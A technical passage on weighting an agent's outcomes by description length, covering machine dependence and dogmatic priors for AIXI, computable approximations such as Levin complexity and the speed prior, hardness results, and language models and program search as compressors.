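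Defenders of the universal prior answer the objection that it depends on the choice of machine by saying that different priors converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that it is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that these approximations don't always converge, so an agent that has to use them can't rely on both answers.

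Observation does not correct the weight an agent gives an outcome. If the agent chooses outcome Y because its machine has a 35-bit program for Y, it can observe Y in every detail and still not learn whether 35 bits was the right length.

Concern weights also depend on which machine defines the description language. An agent with these weights acts as if it were learning which world it is in, but when one action affects several people in the same world, the machine's influence is permanent. If the agent locates people by room number, it favours the person in room 10 over the person in room 100, because 10 has a shorter description. A machine that counted rooms from the other end of the corridor would favour someone else, and the agent could meet everyone in the building without finding a reason to change its weights.

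### Machines that ruin AIXI

Even an agent's beliefs can go uncorrected if its choices determine what evidence it gets. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this to show that AIXI has no counterpart of the invariance theorem.

Leike and Hutter build their "dogmatic prior" around any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. They construct a hypothesis that makes the same predictions as AIXI's ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but predicts that the reward will drop to 0 forever once the agent departs from it. They then give this hypothesis 1/ε times the weight of the ordinary mixture, where ε is a small number. Nothing the agent observes while following the policy changes the relative weight of the two, so it could test the predicted penalty only by departing from the policy.

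Suppose ε is 1/1000 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under the ordinary mixture, AIXI expects an average reward of 0.01 from doing nothing and 0.9 from working. Under the dogmatic prior, doing nothing is still worth 0.01, but working is worth only 0.9/1,001, or about 0.0009. AIXI therefore does nothing, and keeps doing so as long as it expects an average reward of more than 0.001 from doing nothing.

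This requires only a very small change of language, at least when translating from the ordinary machine to the dogmatic one. Leike and Hutter calculate that when ε is 1/1000, any program for the ordinary machine needs at most ten extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine.

A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI perform worse than chance. If AIXI earns a reward for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, the prior can keep it on a policy that gets one bit in three right, while random guessing would get half right.

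Another machine makes AIXI indifferent between all its options. Suppose AIXI has two actions and only the first m steps count toward its utility. The machine treats the first m bits of every program as coin tosses, one for each step, and switches the agent's action to the other one whenever the bit is 1. The environment then receives random actions whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same value. This machine is clearly odd, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

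Leike adds a machine whose construction disables AIXItl without changing any description length. AIXItl, Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI, follows a policy only if it can prove that the policy's claimed value isn't too high. Before running a program, Leike's machine spends some time searching for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, and it would report an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the machine gives the same outputs and weights as an ordinary one. But the axioms can't prove their own consistency, so AIXItl can't rule out the impossible value and never approves any policy.

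### What is left of AIXI's optimality

Hutter originally argued that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", partly because it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property. Given any policy and an alternative, they construct an environment that reproduces the history up to a point where the two policies act differently. If the agent takes the first policy's action at that point, the environment gives a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise it gives 0 forever.

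The other reason was AIXI's score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which is a policy's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* still describes AIXI as the upper bound on this measure "by definition", which is correct if the agent and the measure use the same machine. If the measure uses a different machine, nearly all the weight can fall on an environment that gives the maximum reward forever unless the agent starts with AIXI's first action, in which case it gives the minimum reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and many other policies score close to 1. With some machines, even a policy that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

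AIXI still learns to predict how much reward its own policy will receive, whichever universal machine it uses. It may never learn how much it could have received by acting differently, because it explores too little.

Thompson sampling explores more. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Leike proves that the expected value of its behaviour approaches the best possible value in every environment that the prior includes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the same remedy for bad priors. But Leike's guarantee is weak in a world with traps. An agent that tries everything will eventually fall into one, and if every action is then equally bad, any action counts as optimal.

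### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural, and few people would disagree. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural without using the idea of simplicity that the machine is meant to define.

One option is to choose the smallest universal machine, but this requires deciding how to weigh states against symbols, since a Turing machine with fewer internal states generally needs more symbols. A small machine may also need very long programs. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* describes a universal machine that accepts programs only as runs of 1s, so a 20-bit program can take about a million symbols. The invariance theorem does not apply to this machine.

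Another option is to require short translators between the chosen machine and some standard one. Leike and Hutter note that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. It may not exclude dogmatic machines either, because both translators can be short. One takes ten bits, and the other mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the policy, which takes few bits if the policy is to do nothing.

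Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine by letting all universal machines simulate one another. His contrived machine needs one bit to simulate the ordinary one, while the reverse takes about a million bits. A random walk from each machine to the machines it simulates should therefore rarely visit contrived machines. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine could serve as that machine's probability, and one could use these probabilities to average the weights over all machines.

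Müller shows that the walk doesn't settle by constructing an endless chain in which the first machine leads to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that reaches the first machine has at least that chance of never returning to it.

Some restricted sets of machines give stable probabilities, but Müller shows that no such set is uniquely natural. If we relabel the outputs of such a set by a fixed computable rule, the resulting set also gives stable probabilities but can assign the high ones to different strings. For example, a record of the gas in a box can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and neither order is more correct. Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the constants must fail.

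*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes choosing a universal machine as choosing a scheme for encoding other machines as inputs. It may be easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. This could exclude the most contrived machines, but it doesn't single out one machine, because relabelling the outputs also changes the encoding.

We might also use physics to choose a machine, for instance the one that takes the fewest parts to build. But this uses our knowledge of the laws of nature to choose a prior that should come before any evidence, and people in a world with different laws would choose a different machine. If the weight is part of the agent's values, it can depend on evidence, but then it is unclear why the number of parts in a machine should affect how good an outcome is.

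### Bennett's objection

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that description length is the wrong thing to measure. AIXI's mind is a program that acts on the world through an interpreter. The same program can succeed with one interpreter and fail with another, so the program alone doesn't determine how intelligent the agent is. Bennett instead treats the agent as part of the world, with the universe as the only interpreter. He ranks hypotheses by their "weakness", roughly how many possibilities they leave open, and reports that this did better than description length in experiments.

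*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett et al., 2024) gives a formal argument for this. Suppose there are ten possible outputs in situations an agent hasn't met, and every subset of the ten is equally likely to be the correct set. A rule that fits the past generalises if it permits all the correct outputs. A rule that permits eight of the ten succeeds with probability 2^8/2^10, or 1/4, and one that permits five succeeds with probability 1/32. The weaker rule, which permits more outputs, is eight times as likely to succeed, however long either rule is.

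A defender of short descriptions can reject the assumption that all subsets are equally likely, because it makes past cases useless for predicting which new outputs are correct. If correct outputs tend to follow patterns, a short rule that captures the pattern can do better. Permitting wrong outputs also doesn't count against a rule in this calculation, so a rule that permitted all ten would be certain to succeed.

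Counting possibilities also depends on a vocabulary, since splitting one output into several changes the count. Bennett holds that the agent's physical machinery supplies the vocabulary. Agents with different machinery could then rank the same hypotheses differently. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), he accepts that simplicity of form correlates with generalisation.

His case for weakness matters only if the weight is meant to identify hypotheses that will predict well, and an agent that discounts complicated outcomes isn't trying to generalise. But his point about interpreters still applies, because the description lengths of outcomes also depend on the language.

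### Making the language part of the agent's values

Subjectivists answer that an agent doesn't need a neutral machine if its weights express what it cares about. Its choice of language is then one of its values. If one agent's language favours X and another's favours Y, neither agent is mistaken, just as people who like different music aren't mistaken.

If any description language is allowed, a preference for simplicity hardly constrains the agent. Müller's construction works for any finite list of outcomes, because a machine can give the outcomes short codes in any order and reserve inputs beginning with 1 for ordinary programs. A collector who wants one particular record of a million coin tosses can therefore truthfully claim to prefer simple outcomes, by choosing a machine that gives that record a short code.

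This also weakens the protection against contrived promises, because a language with a short word for the stranger's whole story removes the penalty for the story's details. If all languages are equally legitimate as values, the agent can call such a language different from its own but not defective.

When agents disagree because they use different languages, evidence also cannot resolve the disagreement. In the earlier example, two agents that agree about every fact and assign the same utilities to X and Y still make opposite choices. They can bargain, but neither can show that the other has made an error.

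A designer who wants an agent to share a person's values would have to identify that person's language very precisely. A description that is ten bits too short gives an outcome 1,024 times its proper weight. People can't say which programming language expresses their values, and existing languages have many accidental features, such as short names for whatever their designers expected programmers to use most. If the agent later adopts a more convenient language, it must keep using the old one to calculate the weights, or its values will change.

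## Approximations that can be computed, and their cost

Once a designer has chosen a language, the agent still has to deal with programs that may run forever. One remedy is to charge each program for its running time. Levin complexity, written Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's number of steps to its length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of length(q) + log t(q), over all programs q that print x in t(q) steps.

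Suppose a 40-bit program prints x in about a thousand steps. Its total is 50, so Kt(x) is at most 50. The 25-bit program in the earlier example had run for a trillion steps and might still have printed x. The agent can now ignore it, because a 25-bit program must print x within 2^25 steps, or about 34 million, to keep its total from exceeding 50. Every program shorter than 50 bits has a similar step limit, so a computer can determine Kt(x) exactly.

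### Search with a time limit

Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes the search as a series of phases. Phase i runs every program of length l ≤ i bits for 2^(i−l) steps, so a program one bit shorter gets twice as much time. By Kraft's inequality, a phase takes at most about 2^i steps, and the search finds x after a total of about 2^(Kt(x)+1) steps. At a trillion steps per second, this takes less than 40 minutes if Kt(x) is 50 and 80 billion years if Kt(x) is 100.

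Kt correctly distinguishes the digits of π from random bits. If a 1,000-bit program can calculate the first million binary digits in a trillion steps, their Kt is at most 1,040, while a typical record of a million coin tosses has a Kt of about a million. But a blind search would take about 2^1041 steps to find that program, which a mathematician who knows a formula for π can write in an afternoon.

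Schmidhuber also turns the search into a prior, which he calls the speed prior:

S(x) = sum over phases i of 2^-i × S_i(x),

where S_i(x) is the sum of 2^-length over the programs whose output begins with x in phase i. A program of l bits that needs t steps succeeds in phase l + log t and in every later phase, so it contributes about 2 × 2^-2l / t in total. Each extra bit of length divides the contribution by four, and each doubling of the running time halves it. A computer can calculate S(x) to within a billionth by running 30 phases, because all the later phases together add less than that. An outcome whose weight is far below a billionth needs more phases, and each one takes twice as long as the one before.

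The speed prior, used as a prior, implies claims about the world that evidence could count against. Schmidhuber infers from it that the probability of our universe lasting 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^-n, and that apparently random events such as radioactive decay follow a hidden pattern that a short, fast program produces. The speed prior is harder to defend as a weight on outcomes. If two histories have programs of the same length but one takes 1,024 times as long to compute, the slower history gets about a thousandth of the weight, although it is no harder to describe.

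AIXItl, the time-limited version of AIXI, also tries every program up to a fixed length. Hutter first considered a mixture of all environments whose programs are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per cycle. He rejected this because the agent would still have to plan by brute force. In chess, it would outplay only other brute-force players with the same time limit, which play very poorly.

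AIXItl instead searches for policies that estimate their future reward. Before it acts, it checks every proof up to a fixed length and keeps the policies proven never to overestimate that reward. In each cycle, it runs every remaining policy of up to l bits for t steps and takes the action chosen by the policy with the highest estimate. This takes on the order of t × 2^l steps per cycle.

For l = 100, the factor 2^l is about 1.27 × 10^30. If each policy gets a million steps and the computer runs 10^18 steps per second, AIXItl needs about 40 billion years to choose one action. A hundred bits holds about 12 typed characters, so few useful policies would fit. The search for proofs takes even longer. Checking all proofs of up to 200 bits takes roughly 200² × 2^200, or 6 × 10^64, steps, and Hutter expects useful proofs to be far longer than the policies they concern. He also concedes that AIXItl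 may pass over a good policy if computing a justification for its choices takes too long.

### What makes short descriptions hard to find

A designer can also set a time limit. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. Because each program runs for at most t(n) steps, trying them all gives the exact answer, but this takes time exponential in n. A much faster method might exist.

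Whether such a method exists depends on whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Liu and Pass (2020) prove in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard on average". This means that every efficient algorithm, even one that uses random numbers, gets K^t wrong for at least a certain share of the strings of any large enough length n, such as one in n². The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) that is at least slightly larger than n.

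One half of the proof uses a function that takes a number l and a string, runs the first l bits of the string as a program for t(n) steps, and returns l together with the program's output. Anyone who could reverse this function could find the shortest program for a string x by trying l = 1, 2, 3 and so on until they found one. So if K^t is hard to compute, the function must be hard to reverse.

The other half uses pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. One-way functions make such generators possible. A generator's output has low K^t, because the seed and the generator describe it, while nearly all strings of coin tosses have high K^t. An algorithm that computed K^t for every string would therefore distinguish the two. An algorithm that is only usually right might fail on exactly the generator's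 outputs, which are rare among all strings. Liu and Pass avoid this problem by building a generator whose outputs are spread too widely for the algorithm to fail on nearly all of them.

Approximating the length of the shortest description is also hard. Guessing that a million-bit string has a shortest description of a million bits is right to within about 20 bits for all but roughly one string in a million. Liu and Pass show that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can do much better than this kind of guess on random strings.

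The theorem doesn't show that an agent's own outcomes are hard to compress, because an agent doesn't usually evaluate random strings. But some ordinary outcomes would be hard to compress. Suppose the record of an outcome includes a very repetitive file of a million bits, and someone encrypts it with a 256-bit key. The encrypted file still has a description of perhaps a few thousand bits, which consists of a short description of the original file, the key and the encryption program. If the encryption is secure, no efficient compressor can find that description, and the measured length rises to about a million bits. The encryption alone would then make an agent that uses the multiplied rule ignore the outcome almost completely.

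Time limits can also make the total length depend on the order of description. Without a time limit, describing A and then B given A takes about as many bits as describing B and then A given B. According to *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024), Longpré and Mocas showed that this symmetry fails for time-bounded descriptions if one-way functions exist. For example, once two 1,000-bit primes have been described, their product takes almost no extra bits, but specifying the primes after the product may take hundreds more, because no known fast program finds them. An agent that adds up the lengths of an outcome's parts must therefore fix their order.

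In *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP* (2023), Liu and Pass give a similar result for Levin complexity. They consider algorithms that decide whether Kt(x) is at most k. If an algorithm may give some wrong answers, the problem is mildly hard on average exactly when a slightly weaker kind of one-way function exists. If it must return either a correct answer or no answer, the problem is mildly hard on average exactly when some problems solvable in exponential time have no efficient randomised solution. Most computer scientists believe both conditions hold, but nobody has proved either.

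Finding the shortest description can be hard even when only a narrower kind of description is allowed. A grammar, for example, describes a string by rules that replace one symbol with several. The rules S → AA, A → BB and B → abc produce abcabcabcabc, and their right-hand sides contain seven symbols instead of the string's 12. Finding the smallest grammar for a string is NP-hard. A fast method that always found it would give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, which would mean that P = NP.

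A further result, from *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026), needs no unproven assumption, but it applies only to searches that test candidate programs and learn only a score for how much of the target each one reproduces. It concerns programs with several choices left open, such as which number to subtract at each step. The search is hard when the score does not rise until many choices are right at once. One example has 40 choices with two options each. If each correct choice raises the score separately, the best search needs 21 tests on average. If the score rises only when a block of ten is right, it needs 2,047. If all 40 must be right together, it needs about 550 billion.

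In a related class of programs where the score is equally flat, a little arithmetic on the first number in the target gives all the choices. Knowledge of the problem can therefore replace search, but Silva proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of built-in knowledge removes at most one bit of search. A mathematician who writes a program for π, for example, first had to do the work of learning the formula.

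| Task | What is proved | What remains a conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Computing K | No algorithm can do it for every string | Nothing |
| Computing K^t for nearly all strings | Hard if and only if one-way functions exist | That one-way functions exist |
| Finding the smallest grammar | Hard unless P = NP | That P and NP differ |
| Finding a program by score alone | Exponentially many tests in the worst case | Nothing |

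### Statistical codes

Most practical codes avoid these searches by looking for only a few kinds of pattern. Normalised maximum likelihood, a refined form of MDL, takes the highest probability that any hypothesis in a family assigns to the data. It then finds the same maximum for every possible dataset of that length and divides the first probability by the sum of these maxima.

For two tosses of a coin of unknown bias, the highest probability that any bias gives is 1 for two heads, 1 for two tails, and 1/4 for each mixed sequence. These add up to 2.5, so two heads take log 2.5, or 1.32 bits, and heads followed by tails takes 3.32 bits. In the earlier example with 2,000 ones among 10,000 bits, the correction is about 7 bits, so the total is about 7,226 bits, compared with 7,233 for the two-part code.

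This code treats a string as simple if ones are much more or less common than zeros. It ignores their order, so it treats the digits of π and a string of alternating zeros and ones as being as complex as coin tosses.

Two-part codes can use much richer hypotheses. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) applies one to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For one puzzle, the initial model takes 17.9 bits and leaves 12,359 bits of data to specify. A model that captures the rule takes 127.4 bits and leaves only 1,711.3. Each example counts ten times so that the model's length doesn't dominate the total. The method can only find rules that its built-in vocabulary of shapes, positions and colours can express.

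Context-tree weighting, published by Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens in 1995, predicts each bit from the last few bits. Each context tree specifies which recent bits matter, and for each combination of those bits, the chance of a 1 is estimated from how often a 1 has followed it before. The method averages over all trees up to a maximum depth, giving each tree a weight of 2^-(code length), where the code length is the number of nodes, not counting leaves at the maximum depth.

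With a maximum depth of five, a tree that ignores all context takes 1 bit to describe, a tree that uses only the last bit takes 3, and the full tree takes 31. There are 458,330 such trees, but a computer can average over all of them by updating six nodes for each new bit. At each node, half the weight goes to stopping there and half to looking one bit further back.

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) used this method in place of AIXI's uncomputable mixture. The resulting agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, planned by sampling possible futures. According to *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), its tree grows at most in proportion to the number of cycles and is usually far smaller than the full tree. Later researchers tried neural networks instead, for example by training them on the outputs of randomly chosen programs.

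A context tree predicts alternating zeros and ones almost perfectly, but it misses patterns that depend on bits further back than its depth. If a block of a thousand random bits repeats forever, a tree of depth five predicts the next bit only slightly better than chance. The digits of π still take about a million bits, because no short run of recent digits is known to help predict the next one.

### General compressors

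The compressor gzip would find the repeated block. It replaces a stretch of data with a pointer to an earlier copy and gives common symbols shorter code words. It misses simple numerical patterns, such as 110, 113, 116, 119, because no stretch repeats.

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of encoding a 592-bit sequence made of number ranges and a repeated fragment. Gzip uses more than 592 bits, a language model 416, and a short program 320. The program uses 181 of its bits to list numbers that follow no pattern, and only 21 or 24 bits for each range.

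Gzip also compresses short inputs poorly, because they contain little earlier data to point back to. In the same paper, it reduces 16-byte pieces of audio to 96.6% of their size, 128-byte pieces to 62.2%, and a megabyte to 39.8%. An agent that used gzip on outcome descriptions of one or two lines would mostly be measuring how many characters they contain.

The Coding Theorem Method estimates Kolmogorov complexity more directly, by running a large set of very small machines and counting how often each string appears as output. A string that makes up one output in a thousand gets an estimated description length of about 10 bits. The Block Decomposition Method extends this to longer strings by cutting them into blocks and adding up the blocks' estimated description lengths, adding less for repeated blocks. It can detect simple blocks that gzip would treat as random, but the result depends on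 where the cuts fall, and it misses rules that link distant blocks, such as the rule that generates the bits of π, because each block looks random on its own.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) report in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that the estimates generally agree across "natural" reference machines. Deciding which machines are natural is still difficult.

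### Language models as compressors

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or a piece of a word. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains how to read a code length from these probabilities:

L(x given c) = − sum over t of log P(token t given the prompt c and the earlier tokens).

If a description has three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/64, its length is 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 bits. An arithmetic coder can turn these probabilities into a code of nearly this length. The model, the prompt, the formatting and the tokenization are all part of the code, so changing any of them can change the length.

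*Know Your Limits* (2025) calls large language models by far the most effective compressors of language. They can also compress other data. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, reduced pieces of images to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG and 30.3% for FLAC, which are specialised formats for images and audio.

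These figures exclude the size of the model, which the recipient needs for decoding. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes about 1.1 × 10^12 bits. An agent that already contains the model can treat this size as a constant and ignore it when comparing outcomes. But K(x) is at most L(x) plus the length of the decoder, which includes the model. With a decoder that long, we can't conclude from a small L(x) that x is simple, because the model may have memorised x.

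Simplicity, as measured by a language model, is therefore closer to familiarity in the model's training data. A model that has memorised the opening digits of π will give them a very short code, but it needs about 3.3 bits for each digit after those, as it would for random digits, unless it can calculate them. A familiar disaster, such as a house fire, can get a shorter description than an unfamiliar but much simpler event.

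Some researchers have argued that training a model to predict the next token approximates Solomonoff induction. Zenil and colleagues tested this on 26 models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters by having them predict digits produced by a class of 177,591 programs. The test relies on the fact that a mixture giving one tenth of its weight to a code assigns every string at least a tenth of the probability that the code does. The mixture can therefore encode any string with at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32, more bits than the code uses.

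The comparison code only counted how often each digit had appeared. After 24 digits, the best model needed 4.5 bits more than this code, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. None stayed within 3.32 bits of it. Over 256 digits, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three best models, which would fit a mixture that gave the code a smaller weight. The gap kept growing for others. This is evidence against treating ordinary language models' probabilities as universal weights, though the test didn't include the largest models.

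### Finding short programs

A language model can also write a program for the data instead of supplying probabilities. In the KoLMogorov Test, a model is given a sequence of bytes and has to write the shortest program that prints it. Yoran and colleagues used text, human DNA and audio in pieces of 128 bytes, as well as artificial sequences generated by random programs in a small language they designed. They ran each program to check its output, then measured its compressed length.

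The first four numeric columns show how often the program printed the right sequence. The last column gives the average length of correct programs for artificial sequences, as a multiple of the gzip length.

| Model | Text | DNA | Audio (8-bit) | Artificial | Length compared with gzip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.5% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 33.3% | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 50.3% | 36.4% | 44.7% | 1.65 |
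| SeqCoder-8B | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 92.5% | 0.56 |

Yoran and colleagues trained a smaller model, SeqCoder-8B, on a million artificial sequences and their programs. It learned to find the patterns that the small language produces, but almost nothing it learned carried over to real data.

In a sample of the general models' correct programs for real data, more than 95% just repeated the input in some form, so they had found no pattern. This shows that a program can be correct and still give a very poor estimate of complexity. Llama's accuracy on audio fell from 47.1% for 16 bytes to 14.2% for 128 bytes. Both general models date from 2024, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

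Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, look for short descriptions without a language model. Their system, CompressARC, trains a small neural network from random weights on each ARC puzzle alone. The network turns random noise into a complete set of grids, including the missing answer grid. Training minimises an estimate of the bits needed to specify the noise plus the bits needed to correct errors in the known grids. The system's answer is the grid that the trained network produces for the missing one.

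In one puzzle, the solver must colour boxes according to their position. After training, nearly all the information in the noise describes where the dividing lines are and which colour goes with which direction, which is much how a person would explain the rule. With two guesses per puzzle, the system solved 20% of the public evaluation set and 34.75% of the training set. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it needed about 20 minutes per puzzle on one ordinary graphics card, and the paper describing it won third prize. A standard network trained only on the puzzle's examples solved 0.75%. OpenAI's o3, trained on huge amounts of data, had already scored 87.5% on a different set of ARC puzzles.

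CompressARC is fast partly because it never writes out the description. Encoding the noise would take time exponential in the length of its code, so Liao and Gu calculate the expected length instead. An agent that only needs to weight outcomes could do the same. However, the estimate leaves out the network's 76,000 weights, which differ from puzzle to puzzle, so it isn't the length of a complete description. Much of the system's knowledge is also built into the design of the network, which treats a puzzle the same way if someone rotates the grids or swaps the colours.

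Silva's system, OMNIS, searches for explicit programs and accepts one only if it is shorter than the data and correctly predicts terms that were not used in the search. For the centre column of Rule 30, a simple cellular automaton with chaotic behaviour, it found a 74.5-bit program that produces the first 500 bits, which would take about 500 bits to encode with a statistical code. OMNIS found accepted programs for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences (61%) from mathematics and cellular automata. Many of these were duplicates, and it solved only 606 of the 2,095 distinct sequences (29%). All the sequences come from short rules, so the success rate would probably be lower on records of real events.

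### A recipe for weighting outcomes

A designer who still wants to weight outcomes by their complexity can proceed in five steps:

1. Choose a format for describing outcomes, including which details to record and in what order.
2. Choose a code for that format and fix it before looking at the options.
3. Measure L(o) for each outcome.
4. Set w(o) = 2^-L(o).
5. For each action, add up P(o) × w(o) × u(o), and take the action with the highest total.

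Suppose an agent controls a greenhouse heater, and an outcome is a string of 24 bits with a 1 for each hour the heater ran. In outcome X, it ran in the 3rd, 9th, 14th and 20th hours. In outcome Y, it was off for six hours, on for six, off for six and on for six. The plants do equally well in both, so each outcome has a utility of 10, and the agent can bring about either with certainty.

The first compressor records the number of ones in a string, which takes 5 bits, and then identifies the string among all those with that number of ones. The second step takes 14 bits for X, which is one of 10,626 strings with four ones, and 22 bits for Y, which is one of 2,704,156 strings with twelve.

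The second compressor records whether the heater starts on or off (1 bit), how many times it switches (5 bits) and when. There are 490,314 ways to place X's eight switches, so recording when they happen takes 19 bits. Y's three switches can be placed in 1,771 ways, so recording them takes 11 bits.

| Code | L(X) | L(Y) | Ratio of weights | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the ones | 19 | 27 | X has 256 times Y's weight | X |
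| Counts the switches | 25 | 17 | Y has 256 times X's weight | Y |

The agent's preference reverses, although nothing about the greenhouse has changed. Y would need a utility above 2,560 to win under the first code, and X would need the same under the second. Under the normalised rule, the weights cancel because both outcomes are certain, but they could still reverse a choice between gambles.

Combining the codes helps only a little. The agent could use one extra bit to state which code it is using and then pick the shorter description. X would take 20 bits and Y 18, so Y would outweigh X by a factor of four. But suppose the designer adds seven more codes, none of which shortens either description, and uses one bit to select the code that counts ones and four bits to select any other. X still takes 20 bits, but Y now takes 21, so the agent chooses X again.

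The choice of code is even harder to notice when a language model is used. Replacing one word in a description with a synonym to which the model assigns 1/256 of the probability adds the same 8 bits. The designer would have to settle on one wording and one model, and keep both even after a better model came out.

Fitting the code to records of past outcomes makes the weight 2^-L(o) approximate how often o has happened, because the best code for those records gives the shortest codewords to the most frequent outcomes. This choice of code seems less arbitrary, but multiplying the weight by P(o) then counts probability twice, so the agent neglects rare outcomes more than their rarity justifies.

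A more cautious designer could run the last three steps with several reasonable codes and use the weights only if every code leads to the same action. In the greenhouse example, the codes lead to different actions, so the agent would ignore the weights. It could then choose either outcome, since the plants do equally well in both.

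## Keeping an agent's descriptions manageable

An agent needs a code that it can apply to outcomes it has never listed, because there are usually far too many to list. If a household robot records 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether each door is locked and whether each floor is dry, there are 2^30 possible outcomes, or about a billion. With 40 features there are about a trillion.

The robot therefore has to calculate weights from parts that many outcomes share. In the simplest code, each feature has its own description length, so an outcome's length is the sum of 30 lengths and its weight is the product of 30 factors. If the features are also independent and each adds its own amount to utility, the robot can calculate an action's multiplied score from two numbers per feature (the expected weight factor and the expected weighted utility), without going through the billion outcomes.

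Features usually aren't independent. A burst pipe might change six of them at once, including whether the floor is wet and whether the water pressure is low. Suppose the original code uses one bit for each of 30 features. The robot then adds a word for "burst pipe" and begins each description with a bit that shows whether it uses the word. An outcome with all six signs of a burst pipe now takes 25 bits, one for the word and 24 for the other features. Every other outcome takes 31. Adding the word therefore changes the weights of all billion outcomes. About 17 million become 32 times heavier, and the rest lose half their weight.

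The robot can recalculate each weight when it needs it, instead of recalculating them all at once. But any weights it has stored are now out of date, and so are the plans it based on them. The more concepts it adds, the more often it has to recheck its plans, so it needs a way to decide which concepts are worth having.

### Which concepts to keep

MDL supplies a rule. The agent's library, its stock of named concepts, plays the part of the hypothesis in a two-part code:

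total length = L(library) + sum of L(description given the library).

A concept belongs in the library if it shortens the descriptions by more bits in total than its definition takes. Suppose the definition takes 40 bits and the concept saves 6 bits in each of ten descriptions. The net saving is 20 bits, so the agent should keep the concept. If only six descriptions used it, it would save just 36 bits, and the agent should drop it.

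The number of bits a new concept saves depends on what else is in the library. If another concept already shortens four of the ten descriptions in the same way, the new one saves only 36 bits. Adding a concept also makes the names of the others longer. With 64 equally common concepts, each use of a name takes 6 bits, and a 65th raises this by about 0.022 bits. That is negligible for one description, but over 1,000 uses it adds about 22 bits, which would cancel the gain of 20.

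The same trade-off applies to learning logic programs, which consist of if-then rules. Suppose a learner knows only who each person's mother and father are. Defining "grandparent" then takes four rules, one for each combination of mother and father. If the learner first defines "parent", which takes two rules, "grandparent" takes only one more. With "parent" defined, "great-grandparent" also takes one rule instead of eight.

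MDL also limits how many rules the learner adds to account for exceptions. Identifying one exception among 1,000 examples takes about 10 bits. A 30-bit rule that explains two exceptions takes more bits than listing them, so the learner treats them as noise. If the rule explains four, it takes fewer bits than listing them, so the learner adds it.

### Rules that slow a planner down

A concept that saves bits can still waste time, because the agent has to check whether it applies. Suppose a rule takes 3 milliseconds to test and saves 100 milliseconds when it applies, which is in one decision out of 50. It saves an average of 2 milliseconds per decision, less than the 3 spent testing it, so the agent would be faster without it. Researchers call this the utility problem, where "utility" means the usefulness of a piece of knowledge, not the value of an outcome.

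Fikes, Hart and Nilsson warned in a 1972 paper on robot plans that a growing stock of plans could overwhelm a problem solver, as Kennedy and De Jong (2003) recount in *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar*. Minton (1985), in *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving*, described a program that saved a fragment of a plan only if it was often used or helped with a difficult subproblem. In *Acquiring effective search control rules*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) stated the general condition that the total benefit of applying a rule has to exceed the total effort of testing whether it applies.

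Minton tested this condition on PRODIGY, a planner that learned rules for choosing its next step by analysing its own successes and failures. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, summarises the experiments, which Minton published in 1988 and which covered stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY first learned rules from training problems, then discarded those that it measured as taking more time to use than they saved, typically keeping about 20%. On test problems of increasing difficulty, the remaining rules made it two to three times as fast, close to the speed-up from rules written by hand. Simplifying the rules and discarding the bad ones were both critical to this result.

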